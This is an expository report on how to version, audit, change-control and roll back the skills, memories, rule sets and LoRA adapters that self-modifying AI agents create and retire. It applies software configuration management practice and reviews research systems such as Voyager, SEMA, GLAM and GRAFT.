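# Governing the learned components that an AI system adds to and removes from itself

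## What it means for an AI to add and remove parts of itself

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that developers set through training and usually leave unchanged after release. An agent is a program built around such a model that lets it take many steps, such as running code, editing files and checking results. Some agents keep learning after release, and many of these store what they learn in separate pieces outside the model's main weights. A piece might be a page of instructions for filling in a PDF form, a note about a past failure, an if-then rule or a small file of extra weights. In the systems this report covers, the agent also decides when to add, change or remove a piece.

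A learned component is a separately stored, addressable piece of an AI system that is produced from experience and can change how the system behaves. The most important of these conditions is that the piece is addressable, meaning it has a name or location, so the system or a person can read it, switch it off or delete it without changing anything else. A system's library consists of all its components and the mechanism that selects among them. The active set is the part of the library that can influence behaviour at a given moment, and the router is the mechanism that picks which active component, if any, to apply to a task. A router can be separate code or simply the model reading a list of descriptions.

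### Neither a weight update nor a plug-in

Developers usually teach a trained model something new by fine-tuning it, which means showing it more examples and adjusting its weights slightly after each batch. Each lesson ends up spread across the network, so nobody can remove one, such as how to fill in PDF forms, and keep the ones that came after it. Fine-tuning on one task after another also tends to damage earlier abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. *CaLLM* (Celik, Vettoruzzo and Vanschoren, 2026) cites earlier work in which a few rounds of sequential training severely degraded a model's general abilities, even though the training changed only a small set of added weights. The lessons therefore have to be kept separate, because making each update small is not enough to prevent this damage.

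A learned component is harder to distinguish from a plug-in, because the two can be identical files. Li (2026) distinguishes them by their history in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, a survey of agents that maintain their own libraries. A Python function is a tool if a developer supplies it and the agent only calls it, but a skill if the agent proposed it, revised it based on its own runs, and later maintains it. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) similarly defines self-evolution by its "locus of autonomy" (who curates the data and schedules the updates) rather than by the algorithm.

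Many components are first written by people and later changed by the AI system. When Anthropic introduced its format for written skills in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), people wrote and installed the skills, and the company hoped that agents would eventually create, edit and evaluate their own. If an agent rewrites an expert's skill, the skill is probably best treated as a learned component from the first rewrite, because the text is no longer the one the expert approved.

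### Three families of component

The first family consists of written skills and memories. These are commonly stored in a SKILL.md file, which Agent Skills' *Specification* defines as a text file inside a folder. The file must open with a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024, followed by free-form instructions. The folder may also hold scripts and reference documents. The agent loads this material in stages. At startup it reads only the names and descriptions, about 100 tokens for each skill (a token is a word or part of one). It reads the full instructions when a task seems to call for them, and the other files only when it needs them. In Anthropic's PDF example, the model opens a separate page on forms only when it has a form to fill in. If a skill's description is badly written, the model may never read the instructions, which can make a good skill useless.

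An agent can write such material for itself. In *SimSkill* (Bie, 2026), an agent built around a traffic simulator looks for gaps in its own abilities, sets itself tasks, has a critic check the solutions, and stores the results as memories of episodes, procedures and facts. The underlying model does not change. On held-out tests, verified task completion rose by up to 25 percentage points, though memory did not help every model.

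The growing skill library goes back to *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an agent that plays Minecraft. GPT-4 chose its own goals in the game and wrote small programs, with names such as craftStoneShovel, to achieve them. It had up to four rounds to repair a program using the game's feedback and error messages, and a second instance of GPT-4 judged whether the task was done. Only programs that passed were added to the library, indexed by their descriptions, and the system retrieved the five closest matches for each later task. On four unseen tasks in a fresh world, Voyager needed 18 to 21 rounds of prompting on average with its library and 26 to 36 without it. A different agent, AutoGPT, failed all twelve of its attempts alone but succeeded in four of twelve with Voyager's programs. Three runs per task is a small sample, but AutoGPT's improvement suggests that some of the useful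 knowledge was in the library and not only in the agent that wrote it.

Adapters are the second family. Here the large pre-trained model, the base model, stays frozen, and each new lesson goes into a small set of added weights. The usual method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A layer of the network multiplies its input $x$ by a large matrix $W$. LoRA leaves $W$ alone and adds a correction built from two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$:

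$$h' = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

The rank $r$ sets how thin the two matrices are, and $\alpha$ scales the correction. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while $A$ and $B$ at rank 8 together hold 65,536. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (2026) notes that a full adapter has one such pair for every layer that benefits. Unloading the adapter file restores the base model's exact original behavior.

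Celik and colleagues use the router to manage a pool of these adapters. Each adapter has a stored vector that summarises the data it learned from. For each incoming batch of text, the router averages the frozen model's internal representations into a single vector and measures its distance from each stored vector. If the nearest adapter is close enough, the system loads it and trains it further. If none is close, the system creates a new adapter when the pool has room, or trains over the least-used one when the pool is full. Training over an adapter removes one component and adds another in the same step, and no copy of the old weights remains. Celik and colleagues argue that the router groups similar tasks well enough to prevent such losses in practice.

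Storing knowledge in separate adapters only partly solves the forgetting problem, because a system can keep the knowledge intact and still fail to apply it to the right task. According to *Latent-LoRA* (2026), once every adapter is frozen, an old task can get worse in only two ways: the router gives weight to the wrong adapter, or several adapters interfere when the system blends them. *The Geometry Is the Memory* (Heidari, Veasey and Tepper, 2026) makes the same point about selection and lists ambiguity between tasks as an unsolved limitation of its own router.

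Rule sets, the third family, are the simplest to picture. In *When Rules Learn*, Tao, Hu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that improves searches for Chinese court cases by rewriting the query. One rule is to add synonyms for each key legal concept. At every step the agent writes a new rule, tests a combination of rules, or eliminates one. To eliminate a rule, the model votes seven times on whether any rule should go, then seven times on which one, and each decision needs a majority. With the largest model tested, the evolved rules reached an average recall (the share of relevant cases found) of 61.55 per cent, against 60.52 for three rules written by people and 58.69 for the unmodified query. With the smallest model, the agent's rules scored 60.29, slightly below the human ones. The gains are therefore small, and they depend on how well the model judges its own rules.

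### The life of one component

An AI system adds a component in response to evidence that something is missing. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes TrackRL, a system that uses failures as this evidence. While the main model trains by trial and error, a second model reads failed attempts at the tasks with the lowest success rates and extracts lessons from them.

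A lesson then becomes a proposal, though a sensible proposer can also propose nothing. For an agent that operates a computer, *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026) offers five choices: create a skill, edit one, delete one, do nothing, or mark the evidence as unresolved. The surrounding code blocks any new skill based on fewer than five observations.

*SkillCycle* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) then compares the old and edited rules using the same model, tasks and random seeds. It tests each edit on the relevant tasks and then tests the assembled collection, because edits that help individually can still conflict. If the collection fails, the system restores the previous one.

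A candidate that passes joins the active set, often on probation. *SkillForge* (2026) gives each skill one of four states (trial, active, stable or retired), and a new skill needs a minimum number of uses before it can leave trial. TrackRL does most of its testing after activation. Its entry check rejects only near-copies of skills that are active or that the system once removed as harmful. The system then randomly supplies or withholds the new skill across attempts at a task and compares the success rates. It cannot remove the skill until it has made enough comparisons.

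An agent that revises its skill library without checking the results can do a good deal of damage. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Chen, 2026), models repeatedly rewrote expert-written skills with no task results to guide them. After thirty rounds, agents using the rewritten skills scored 15 points lower on average on SkillsBench, a benchmark for agent skills, and every model tested did worse on every benchmark. The rewriting pulled each text towards what the model would have written unaided, removing the expert's unusual knowledge first.

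Retirement takes a component out of the active set, whether or not its content is kept. TrackRL does this in two main cases. It removes a skill as harmful when even an optimistic estimate of its effect is below zero, and it retires a task-level skill as no longer needed when the skill adds nothing and the model reliably succeeds without it. *AEL* (2026) uses a cruder threshold, pruning a rule when its recent success rate drops below 0.4.

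Restoring removed components is the least developed step. If the model in TrackRL forgets what a retired skill taught it, new failures may lead the system to write a similar skill, but that skill starts with no record. A skill removed as harmful can never return. Tao and colleagues keep eliminated rules in a separate set, but mainly to stop the agent from proposing similar rules again. A usable archive must also allow retired components to return. *Closing the Feedback Loop* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer with rules that are "deprecated, never deleted". A retired rule stops firing, but the system keeps its text and the log of when it helped or hurt.

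### The library as part of the agent's state

Li treats the library as part of the agent's state, alongside its weights. Evidence from a run is used to choose an edit, which turns the current library $\mathcal{L}_t$ into $\mathcal{L}_{t+1}$, the library the agent draws on in later tasks. This update is a learning rule, much as a weight update is in ordinary training. Testing skills before they are added acts as selection, and maintaining the library acts as regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its past too closely. On this view, deleting a skill counts as learning because it changes the library, while looking one up does not because it changes only what the model reads.

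An experiment by Cui and colleagues gives this view some support. Their agent drew rules from stock charts for 2013 to 2016 and used them to make predictions for 2017. With no rules, it predicted the direction of prices correctly 51.2 per cent of the time. When it kept every rule it had drawn, accuracy fell to 46.3 per cent. When it logged evidence for each rule, retired the bad ones and learned which to prefer, accuracy rose to 56.5 per cent. All three conditions used the same model with frozen weights, so the differences came from the rule library and its upkeep. The test covered only five large American stocks in a mostly rising market, so it is weak evidence about trading in general.

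Li also tries to settle the vocabulary, since "skill" has at least six senses in the literature:

- executable code;
- a short lesson in plain language;
- a SKILL.md package;
- a parametric skill, such as an adapter;
- a memory of a past run;
- a capability label, which only declares what an agent can do.

The survey counts the first four as skills proper and the last two as borderline. A memory is still a learned component whenever the system retrieves it and acts differently as a result. The sense limits how a component can be checked. A unit test can check code, but a plain-language lesson can be judged only indirectly, through later tasks.

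For the changes themselves Li defines ten operators.

| Operator | Effect on the library |
|---|---|
| Add | Inserts a new skill |
| Refine | Edits the content and keeps the interface |
| Rewrite | Changes the body and possibly the interface |
| Merge | Combines several skills |
| Split | Breaks one skill into parts |
| Abstract | Turns a concrete procedure into a template |
| Compose | Chains skills into a larger one |
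| Distill | Compresses records of past runs into a skill |
| Prune | Removes or quarantines a skill |
| Rerank | Changes selection priorities without touching content |

Almost no system implements all ten operators, and early ones such as Voyager mostly add components. Two features of the list matter for control. Rerank can change an agent's behaviour without changing the text of any component, so a log of edited files would not show the change. The list also has no operator for restoring a retired component. Li leaves that to lineage, the part of the survey's skill record that lists which version replaced which.

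The field is very young. Li's set of 124 papers, which has a cutoff of 31 May 2026, contains 2 from 2023, 19 from 2025 and 103 from the first five months of 2026. The set is not exhaustive and includes some neighbouring work, but the field is clearly growing.

Anyone who runs such a system has to work out what it must record about each change, which changes it must be unable to make on its own, and which changes can still be undone. A SKILL.md file, for example, doesn't have to show who wrote it. Whether a change can be undone depends on the design, since one keeps a retired rule with its evidence and another overwrites the adapter with further training.

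## Versions, baselines and change control: what software configuration management offers

Software engineers faced similar questions decades ago, because several people may change a program at once and a fault may only show up months after the change that caused it. Their answer was configuration management, which means naming the parts of a system, controlling changes to them, and tracking which versions are in use. The *Standard for Software Configuration Management Plans* from the engineers' association IEEE (1998) divides this work into four functions: identification, change control, status accounting and audit. IEEE (2012) kept all four in a broader edition that is now inactive. The *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (Johnson, Dempsey and colleagues, 2011), written for the US standards agency NIST, covers much of the same material.

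Suppose an agent works in the accounts office of a small company. Its library holds six written skills and two adapters, and the agent proposes most of the changes to them.

### The four functions in a library of eight components

Identification gives every controlled item, known as a configuration item, a unique name and each of its versions a unique label. Johnson and colleagues let each organisation decide how finely to divide its system, so one may track each laptop and another may treat all its laptops as a single item. For the accounts agent, the natural unit is the component, but more than the eight components needs to be controlled. IEEE also lists test cases, compilers and operating systems among the things a project may need to control, and the equivalents here are the base model, the router, the tools and the tests for new skills. Version numbers on the skills are of little use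 if the agent can edit those tests unnoticed.

A baseline is a set of items that people have reviewed and fixed as the reference for later changes. For each baseline, IEEE wants the plan to state which event creates it, which items it covers, how people establish and change it, and who must authorise a change. The accounts office might create one at each month-end review, though that could be not often enough. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agent Skills Evolve*, traced 84,200 skills through 750,898 recorded changes on the code-hosting site GitHub. Most skills changed only a few times, but 83.1 per cent of successive changes came within a week of each other. If a skill changed several times in a week, a monthly baseline would miss most of those versions.

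Change control covers the path from proposal to release. Suppose a supplier changes its invoice layout and the agent proposes a new version of the skill that reads invoices. The request must at least state the affected item and version, the originator, the date, the urgency, the need for the change and the change itself. Someone then analyses the likely effects, a configuration control board approves or rejects the request, and someone verifies and releases the result. The closing record must identify the new version and give the date and responsible party for both verification and release. Johnson and colleagues add an analysis of the security effects, preferably before approval, and a second check after installation to confirm that the change was made as approved.

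An agent can fill in every field on this form and, unless someone prevents it, can also be the originator, the verifier and the releaser. IEEE's minimum fields do not require three different parties, and a board may consist of one individual, whereas Johnson and colleagues describe a group that typically has two or more. The IEEE standard also has a smaller rule that may be more useful here, which is that the plan must document any difference in how it treats changes from different origins. The office could use that rule to set a stricter route for the agent's requests than for requests from staff.

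Status accounting is the running record of where each item stands. IEEE's minimum is the first approved version, the state of requested changes, and progress in installing approved ones. The accounts office would also want the version now in use and what it depends on:

| Component | Version in use | Depends on | Pending changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| read-invoice | 1.3.0 | PDF library 5.2 | 1.4.0 under test |
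| fill-pdf-form | 2.0.1 | PDF library 5.2 | None |
| convert-currency | 1.0.0 | Exchange-rate service | None |
| update-ledger | 1.2.0 | read-invoice 1.x | None |
| draft-reminder | 1.1.0 | update-ledger 1.x | 1.2.0 approved, not installed |
| close-month | 3.0.0 | update-ledger 1.x, convert-currency 1.x | None |
| supplier-letters (adapter) | 4 | Base model, revision 2 | None |
| tax-terms (adapter) | 2 | Base model, revision 2 | 3 rejected |

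The entry for draft-reminder shows why approval and installation need to be recorded separately. Version 1.2.0 is approved but has never run, so anyone investigating a badly worded reminder has to read version 1.1.0.

An audit compares the record with the actual system. IEEE requires at least one before each item's release, to check how closely the item's physical and functional characteristics match the requirements. In the accounts office, an auditor would check that the stored files are the ones on record and that each skill still does its job. Johnson and colleagues also call for monitoring between audits, to catch undocumented components and unauthorised changes. Monitoring is probably more important than audits for a library that changes itself, because an agent could write a ninth skill overnight that never goes through a formal release.

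### A version for the whole configuration

Version numbers on eight components do not yet identify the system that handled a particular invoice. Each component can be active or inactive, so $n$ components allow $2^n$ active sets: 256 for this library, and more than a million for a library of twenty. Stored versions add to the number. If component $i$ has $v_i$ versions, and at most one of them can be active at a time, the count is

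$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}(v_i+1),$$

which comes to 65,536 for eight components with three versions each.

Nobody can test all of these sets, but that isn't necessary, because a library that goes through forty changes, one at a time, has at most forty-one active sets. Each of those needs a version number, and each new one needs a test before the agent relies on it.

The test has to cover the whole set of components because a component that works in one set can fail in another. One reason is that components compete for tasks. Huang and colleagues describe a design skill whose developers added visualisation keywords to its description, which makes agents more likely to choose it for visualisation requests. That edit is an improvement in a library with no other charting skill, but in a library with a better one, it could draw tasks away from the better skill without any change to that skill's file.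 A change in one component's output can also break another component that uses it. If read-invoice starts writing dates as "5 March" instead of "2026-03-05", its own tests may pass while close-month puts the invoices in the wrong order. SkillCycle's test of the assembled collection can catch failures of this kind.

Johnson and colleagues define a configuration as the components, the way each is configured, and the way they are connected or arranged. For an agent, the arrangement includes the router. A version of the whole can therefore be written as

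$$C_k=\bigl(M,\;R,\;I,\;T,\;\{(c_1,v_1),\dots,(c_m,v_m)\}\bigr),$$

where $M$ is the base model, $R$ the router, $I$ the instructions and $T$ the tools, each at a stated version, and the pairs list the active components with theirs. A change to selection priorities then produces a new $C_k$ even if every component's file stays the same. The agent's log needs only the number $k$ beside each task for an investigator to find out what was running. Repeating the task under $C_k$ may still give a different answer, since models usually choose their words partly at random, but it will at least be the same system.

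A simpler way to trace a fault is to let fewer things vary. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) keep a robot's decision layer fixed while its skill modules change, so that a change in the robot's behaviour can be traced to a module version. An agent that edits its skills, memories and router at the same time loses this advantage, because any of them could have caused the change.

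### Which of the software tools carry over

Developers carry out these functions with a handful of tools, some of which suit learned components better than others. A content hash is a short fingerprint computed from every byte of a file, so even an added comma changes it. It works unchanged on learned components, whether they are text or an adapter's weights. For a skill, the hash should cover the whole folder, because a script can change while SKILL.md stays the same. An operator can also hash the list that defines $C_k$ to get one identifier for the entire configuration. If a vendor hosts the base model, however, the operator usually cannot hash its weights and has to trust the vendor's version name.

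A hash can confirm that two files are identical, but it doesn't measure how similar they are. *SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026), a maintenance system for skill libraries, compares hashes of skill bodies to find duplicates. Song, Pu and Zhao acknowledge that its rules can miss skills that overlap in meaning.

A bill of materials, which lists every part of a product including those from outside suppliers, also needs little adjustment. The component inventory in Johnson and colleagues' guide is close to one, but it assigns each component to exactly one system and one owner, which works badly when agents share a library. If five agents load the same read-invoice skill, one edit changes five systems, and all five lists have to show it.

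Semantic version numbers are harder to transfer. In a number such as 1.3.0, developers raise the first part for a change that breaks existing uses, the second for a compatible addition and the third for a repair. Another program can then accept any 1.x version with some confidence. The scheme suits code skills with defined inputs and outputs. In a written skill, the description is also part of the interface, because the router reads it. The visualisation keywords could redirect tasks across the library despite seeming a small addition, so an edit to a description should probably count as a breaking change until a test of the whole set shows otherwise. The scheme does not suit adapters, because retraining can alter behaviour on any input and developers therefore have no basis for promising compatibility. A plain counter (version 4, version 5) is better because it does not imply that promise.

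A dependency lock records the exact version of everything a program was built and tested with. Adapters need one badly. Training fits the correction $BAx$ to one particular base matrix $W$. If the vendor replaces it with a new matrix $W'$ of the same size, the adapter file may load without any error, and the model will compute

$$W'x+\frac{\alpha}{r}BAx,$$

a combination that nobody has trained or tested.

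Written skills can fail just as quietly. In *Repo2Skill-Evo*, Duan, Shi and colleagues (2026) prepared skills for 57 software projects and examined 105 later releases that had made some of the skills' content wrong. The median release invalidated 92 lines. Agents could still find and load the old instructions, and they received no warning of the changes. The researchers then asked six models to update the old skills using the official record of each release's changes. Average scores ran from 29.9 to 69.7 per cent on a measure that rewards removing stale lines and penalises edits to valid ones. On a set of hard cases, telling the models which files to look at raised the mean score only from 32.8 to 45.0.

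These models are older than the best ones of late 2026, which may do better. The researchers picked releases that affect skills, so their results do not measure how often skills go stale. The results do support Duan and colleagues' recommendation to label every skill with the release it came from, so that an agent can compare the label with the installed version before following the instructions.

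A lock cannot stop an outside service from changing. If the exchange-rate service changes its output, convert-currency may break, regardless of what the record contains. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) introduces *SkillGuard*, a monitor that addresses this problem by extracting a skill's assumptions about its environment as executable checks. A failed check helps locate the part of the skill that needs repair.

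Deprecation periods need the most rethinking. In ordinary software, a deprecated version keeps working for an announced period so that users can move to the new one. Replacing update-ledger 1.2.0 with an incompatible 2.0.0 would mean keeping both until draft-reminder and close-month had moved over. An agent might rewrite those two skills in minutes, so the period could be far shorter than a human team would need. A conventional program names the version it calls, but a router that chooses skills by their descriptions may pick the old version for new work because the two are nearly identical. The operator therefore has to hide the old version from the router and leave it available only to the skills that call it by name.

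### What a comparison of two versions can reveal

Change control depends on being able to find out what a change did. For code, developers read the changelog and run a diff, a line-by-line comparison of two versions. Qin and colleagues point out that a retrained robot skill comes with no changelog, that engineers have to check its behaviour statistically, and that a fault may surface only in the field. The same is true of an adapter.

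A program can of course compare two adapter files number by number, but the result means very little. Take any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $G$. Then

$$(BG)(G^{-1}A)=BA,$$

so an adapter that stores $BG$ and $G^{-1}A$ has exactly the same effect as one that stores $B$ and $A$, although every number in the file may differ. Comparing the products $BA$ removes this problem and leaves a worse one. A reviewer who sees that an entry has moved by 0.002 has no way to tell which tasks will go differently.

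The remaining option is to run both versions and count successes. Suppose the old adapter completes 90 of 100 tasks and the new one completes 86 of another 100. The standard error of the difference is about 4.6 percentage points, so the drop could easily be chance. A unit test for ordinary code, by contrast, passes or fails on a fixed input.

Written and code skills fit the software model much better. Qin and colleagues treat programs and verified written lessons as legible, meaning that people can review them before release and revert them by ordinary means. The GitHub histories partly support this, since Huang and colleagues could sort edits by what had changed and by the apparent motive. A language model that did the sorting at scale matched human labels 82 per cent of the time on the kind of change and 84 per cent on the motive. About half the changes were attempts to improve a skill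 that already worked.

But a readable edit is weak evidence of what the edit does. Huang and colleagues examined 876 changes that developers made for security reasons, running two automated scanners on each skill before and after. One scanner reported fewer serious risks after 15.2 per cent of the changes and more after 12.5 per cent. The other reported fewer after 10.8 per cent and more after 7.3 per cent. Scanners miss things, so some of the many changes that left the results the same may be real improvements. Even so, a stated purpose is a poor substitute for a test, particularly when the same agent writes both the edit and the explanation. Huang and colleagues call for regression tests, which developers rerun after each change to check that nothing has broken.

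A reviewer who compares each version of a skill only with the one just before it may approve a long series of edits that each look harmless. Keeping the original as a baseline would make gradual losses, such as those in Chen's rewritten expert skills, much easier to see.

### Technical debt in a skill library

In programming, technical debt is the extra work that a shortcut creates later. Sculley and colleagues applied the idea to machine learning in 2015, and several of their terms suit skill libraries. One is entanglement, which *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) defines as components so interwoven that modifying one requires changing others. *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (2018) states the principle more bluntly as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Keeping components separate avoids much of the entanglement inside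 the weights, but competition for tasks reintroduces some.

The other main worry is undeclared consumers, which are programs or services that use a component's output without its maintainers' knowledge. Suppose the sales department's agent reads the ledger that update-ledger writes. The dependency column in the status record does not list that agent, so it will not receive a deprecation notice. Logging who reads a component's output, as well as who calls the component, would reveal some of these users. Undeclared use can also create a hidden feedback loop, in which a system's outputs shape its own later inputs. If the accounts agent searches the ledger for lessons, a mistake by update-ledger may later become the evidence for a new skill.

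Song and colleagues apply the idea directly to agents. They define skill technical debt as lasting defects in a library, such as duplicates, missing checks, outdated content and mismatched interfaces. These defects may make skills harder to choose and combine later, even if each skill still works by itself. *SkillOps* describes every skill by its preconditions, operation, output, a check on that output and its known ways of failing. It uses these descriptions, together with logs of past runs, to merge, repair and retire skills.

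On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks in text, the full system completed 79.5 per cent of tasks, against 71.9 per cent without library upkeep. Seven other agents, given the maintained library with no changes to their code, gained between 0 and 2.9 percentage points. Upkeep therefore seems to help a planner built around the same descriptions more than an agent that is simply given the maintained library. One pass over 2,000 skills costs only about a quarter of a US cent.

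The results for large libraries are harder to use. Song and colleagues filled these libraries out with duplicates and artificially damaged copies of real skills, and they give two conflicting accounts of the damaged share. In one, it rises from 15 to 90 per cent as the library grows, while in the other it never exceeds 50 per cent. Their system may well hold steady while some others decline, as they report, but this does not show how much debt a real library can bear.

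Real skill files seem to accumulate defects and keep them. *From Anatomy to Smells* (Hong, Imani and Ahmed, 2026) checked 238 widely used SKILL.md files against 26 recommended writing practices. All but one file broke at least one practice, and the average file broke 10.5. Among the 142 files with more than one version, later edits seldom removed existing defects. The practices come from online advice, and an imperfect automatic detector did most of the counting, so a recorded defect does not prove that a skill works badly.

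One of the defects, the lack of a validation step, makes change control harder. Hong and colleagues found no validation step in 69 per cent of the files, and Huang and colleagues found verification instructions in only 35.2 per cent of their much larger sample. When a skill has no instructions for checking its result, the reviewer of the next version has to work out what a correct result looks like before testing anything.

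## Creation: when a system decides to add a component

Before creating a component, a system has to decide that its library lacks something, and then that it should fill the gap with a new component rather than edit an existing one. Suppose the accounts agent starts to fail on invoices from a new Portuguese supplier. The cause may lie outside the library, such as unreadable scans. If the library is at fault, the agent could add a paragraph to read-invoice or write a separate skill for Portuguese invoices. The edit might break invoices that read-invoice already handles. A separate skill would leave read-invoice unchanged, but the agent would then have to choose between the two skills.

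Designers of adapter systems often settle the second decision in advance by freezing every finished adapter, so the system can only add new ones. The remaining question is how the system detects a gap.

### How SEMA detects a gap

*Self-Expansion of Pre-trained Models with Mixture of Adapters for Continual Learning* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presents SEMA, an image classifier that decides when to add an adapter. Its base model is a frozen vision transformer, a network that passes an image through a stack of layers. SEMA learns tasks one after another, each with ten new classes of image to recognise, and cannot revisit images from earlier tasks.

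Every adapter in SEMA comes with a descriptor, a small network that compresses the signals entering that layer and then tries to reconstruct them. The descriptor learns only from the task that its adapter learned from, so it reconstructs similar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly. Some descriptors make larger errors than others even on familiar inputs. SEMA therefore converts the error $r_k$ of descriptor $k$ into a z-score,

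$$z_k=\frac{r_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k},$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of that descriptor's errors on its own training inputs. A layer calls for a new adapter only when every one of its descriptors finds the input unfamiliar, which means that

$$\min_k z_k>\tau$$

for a threshold $\tau$ set by the developers. With a threshold of 1 and z-scores of 4.0, 3.1 and 0.4, nothing happens, because one descriptor recognises the input.

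When a new task arrives, SEMA goes through these steps:

1. It runs the task's images through the model and checks the layers in order, starting nearest the input.
2. If a layer calls for expansion, the system adds one adapter and one descriptor there, trains them on the whole task and freezes them.
3. It then resumes the check in the later layers, since the new adapter has changed the signals that reach them.
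4. If no layer calls for expansion, the system trains no adapter and reuses the ones it has.

The system can add at most one adapter per layer for each task, and by default only the last three layers can expand.

The router has to grow as well. At each layer it multiplies the input by a matrix with one column per adapter, and a softmax function turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one. The layer then adds up the adapters' outputs in those proportions. A new adapter brings a new column, and SEMA freezes the old columns to protect earlier routing. This protection is incomplete, because the weights must still sum to one. If the new adapter receives weight $w_{\text{new}}$ on some input, the weight of every older adapter on that input becomes

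$$w_k'=w_k\,(1-w_{\text{new}}).$$

A new adapter that takes a weight of 0.3 on an old kind of image therefore weakens all the older adapters by 30 per cent on those images, although none of their files has changed. This is a good reason to rerun the tests for old tasks after every addition.

Wang and colleagues describe SEMA's growth as sub-linear, meaning that the library grows more slowly than the number of tasks. They compared it with a variant that adds a full set of adapters for every task:

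| Benchmark | Tasks | Added weights, one set per task (millions) | Added weights, SEMA (millions) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VTAB | 5 | 0.647 | 0.554 | 14% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 1.066 | 0.645 | 39% |
| ImageNet-R | 20 | 1.904 | 0.617 | 68% |
| ImageNet-A | 20 | 1.904 | 0.560 | 71% |

SEMA's final accuracy was also slightly higher on all four, by 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points. The saving is larger in the longer sequences, as expected if later tasks resemble earlier ones. But the sequences had at most twenty tasks, and the rule doesn't limit the total number of components. If every task were different enough from the earlier ones, each would trigger expansion. The figures also leave out the descriptors, which the system needs to decide when to expand again, though not to classify images.

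A larger weakness is that the rule uses unfamiliarity as a stand-in for failure. If a country changes its tax rate, next month's invoices will look just like last month's, so this kind of detector won't trigger even though the agent gets every total wrong. An unusual invoice that the base model reads correctly could also trigger an unnecessary adapter. Systems that start from failures avoid both mistakes. For example, TrackRL reads failed attempts, and Ratchet writes a skill only after three similar failures. But these systems need a reliable way to recognise failure, which many office tasks lack.

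The threshold mostly determines the size of the library. In SEMA's tests, a lower threshold produced more adapters but changed accuracy only slightly. An operator who logs the threshold and the z-scores that triggered each expansion can later work out which adapters a higher threshold would have prevented.

### What merging leaves for an audit

The simplest alternative is to give every task its own adapter. The system then doesn't have to judge whether there is a gap to fill, but the library grows with every new task. Each task's adapter is a single file, so an auditor can switch it off, rerun the task and see what it contributed.

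Merging goes to the other extreme. In GLAM, a method from Testa, Quarantiello and colleagues (2025), in *GLAM*, the system trains an adapter for each task and keeps the largest 80 per cent of the numbers in each of its matrices. It then averages the result into one of at most five group adapters, which it picks at random. If the group already contains $n$ adapters, the update is

$$\Delta W_G\leftarrow\frac{n}{n+1}\,\Delta W_G+\frac{1}{n+1}\,\Delta\hat W_i,$$

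where $\Delta W_G$ is the group's correction to the base model and $\Delta\hat W_i$ is the pruned correction from the new task. After fifty tasks a typical group holds ten lessons, each at a tenth of its strength. Before use, the system scales the groups and joins them into a single module.

Nobody can switch off what that module learned from one task. An operator who had archived every pruned adapter could subtract one from its group's average, but the system trained later adapters with that contribution in place, so the resulting configuration would be untested. The groups have no meaning either, because adapters are assigned to them at random. Grouping similar adapters together would have made little difference to accuracy on two of the three benchmarks (73.9 per cent against 73.7 for random groups on ImageNet-R, and 85.2 against 84.7 on CIFAR-100). On CUB-200, a set of bird photographs,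 it would have lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points.

| Method | What remains after many tasks | What an auditor can test separately |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter per task | A file for each task | Each task's lesson |
| SEMA | A file for each expansion, with its descriptor | Each adapter, though several tasks may share it |
| GLAM | At most five group adapters, joined for use | Each group, if the operator keeps it |

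Testa and colleagues ran both GLAM and SEMA on sequences of fifty tasks. GLAM was more accurate on all three benchmarks, by 21 points on CUB-200 but by less than one point on ImageNet-R. GLAM also had an extra stage that rebalanced the final classifier after each task, which the SEMA runs lacked. Without that stage, GLAM's accuracy on ImageNet-R fell to 62.5 per cent, below SEMA's 73.0, so merging does not explain GLAM's lead on that benchmark.

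### Recording where an adapter came from

A system can also copy an old adapter and train the copy, rather than edit the original or start from nothing. *GRAFT* (Dinh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that works this way, starting with 28 public adapters for text tasks and 22 for tasks with images. For each new task, the system compares the task's definition with the adapters' descriptions and keywords, picks the closest match and trains a copy of it. It leaves the original unchanged and adds the copy to the library with its own description.

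GRAFT records in the new adapter's metadata the task it now serves, the adapter it started from and the base model it works with. The system uses the base model entry to decide whether the adapter's input needs translating. Some of the public adapters were made for Qwen2.5, a text model, while GRAFT runs on Qwen2.5-VL, a related model that also accepts images. To use a text adapter, GRAFT first applies a matrix that converts Qwen2.5-VL's internal signals into roughly the form the adapter was trained on. After training, it folds that matrix into the saved adapter. If the metadata still listed the old base model, the system would apply the matrix a second time whenever it reused the adapter, garbling the input.

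If someone later finds a fault in a public adapter, the operator can use the record of starting adapters to look up every adapter that descends from it.

Starting from a copied adapter instead of a fresh one raised average accuracy from 82.2 to 83.3 per cent on ten text tasks and from 76.2 to 78.3 per cent on five tasks with images. The text comparison is a little unfair because the copied and fresh adapters could differ in size. Dinh and colleagues report that no run chose an adapter learned earlier in the sequence as its starting point, so the gains came entirely from the public adapters. The benefit of letting the library grow remains unproven.

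*WeAct* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent uses adapters that are already in the library. Its research agent has separate adapters for planning, searching and writing, and it loads or releases one by calling a tool, as it would call a search engine. Each call and its result enter the agent's working history, so an investigator can see which weights produced which step. The operator still has to copy these entries to a permanent log, because WeAct replaces the content of older tool results with placeholders to save space.

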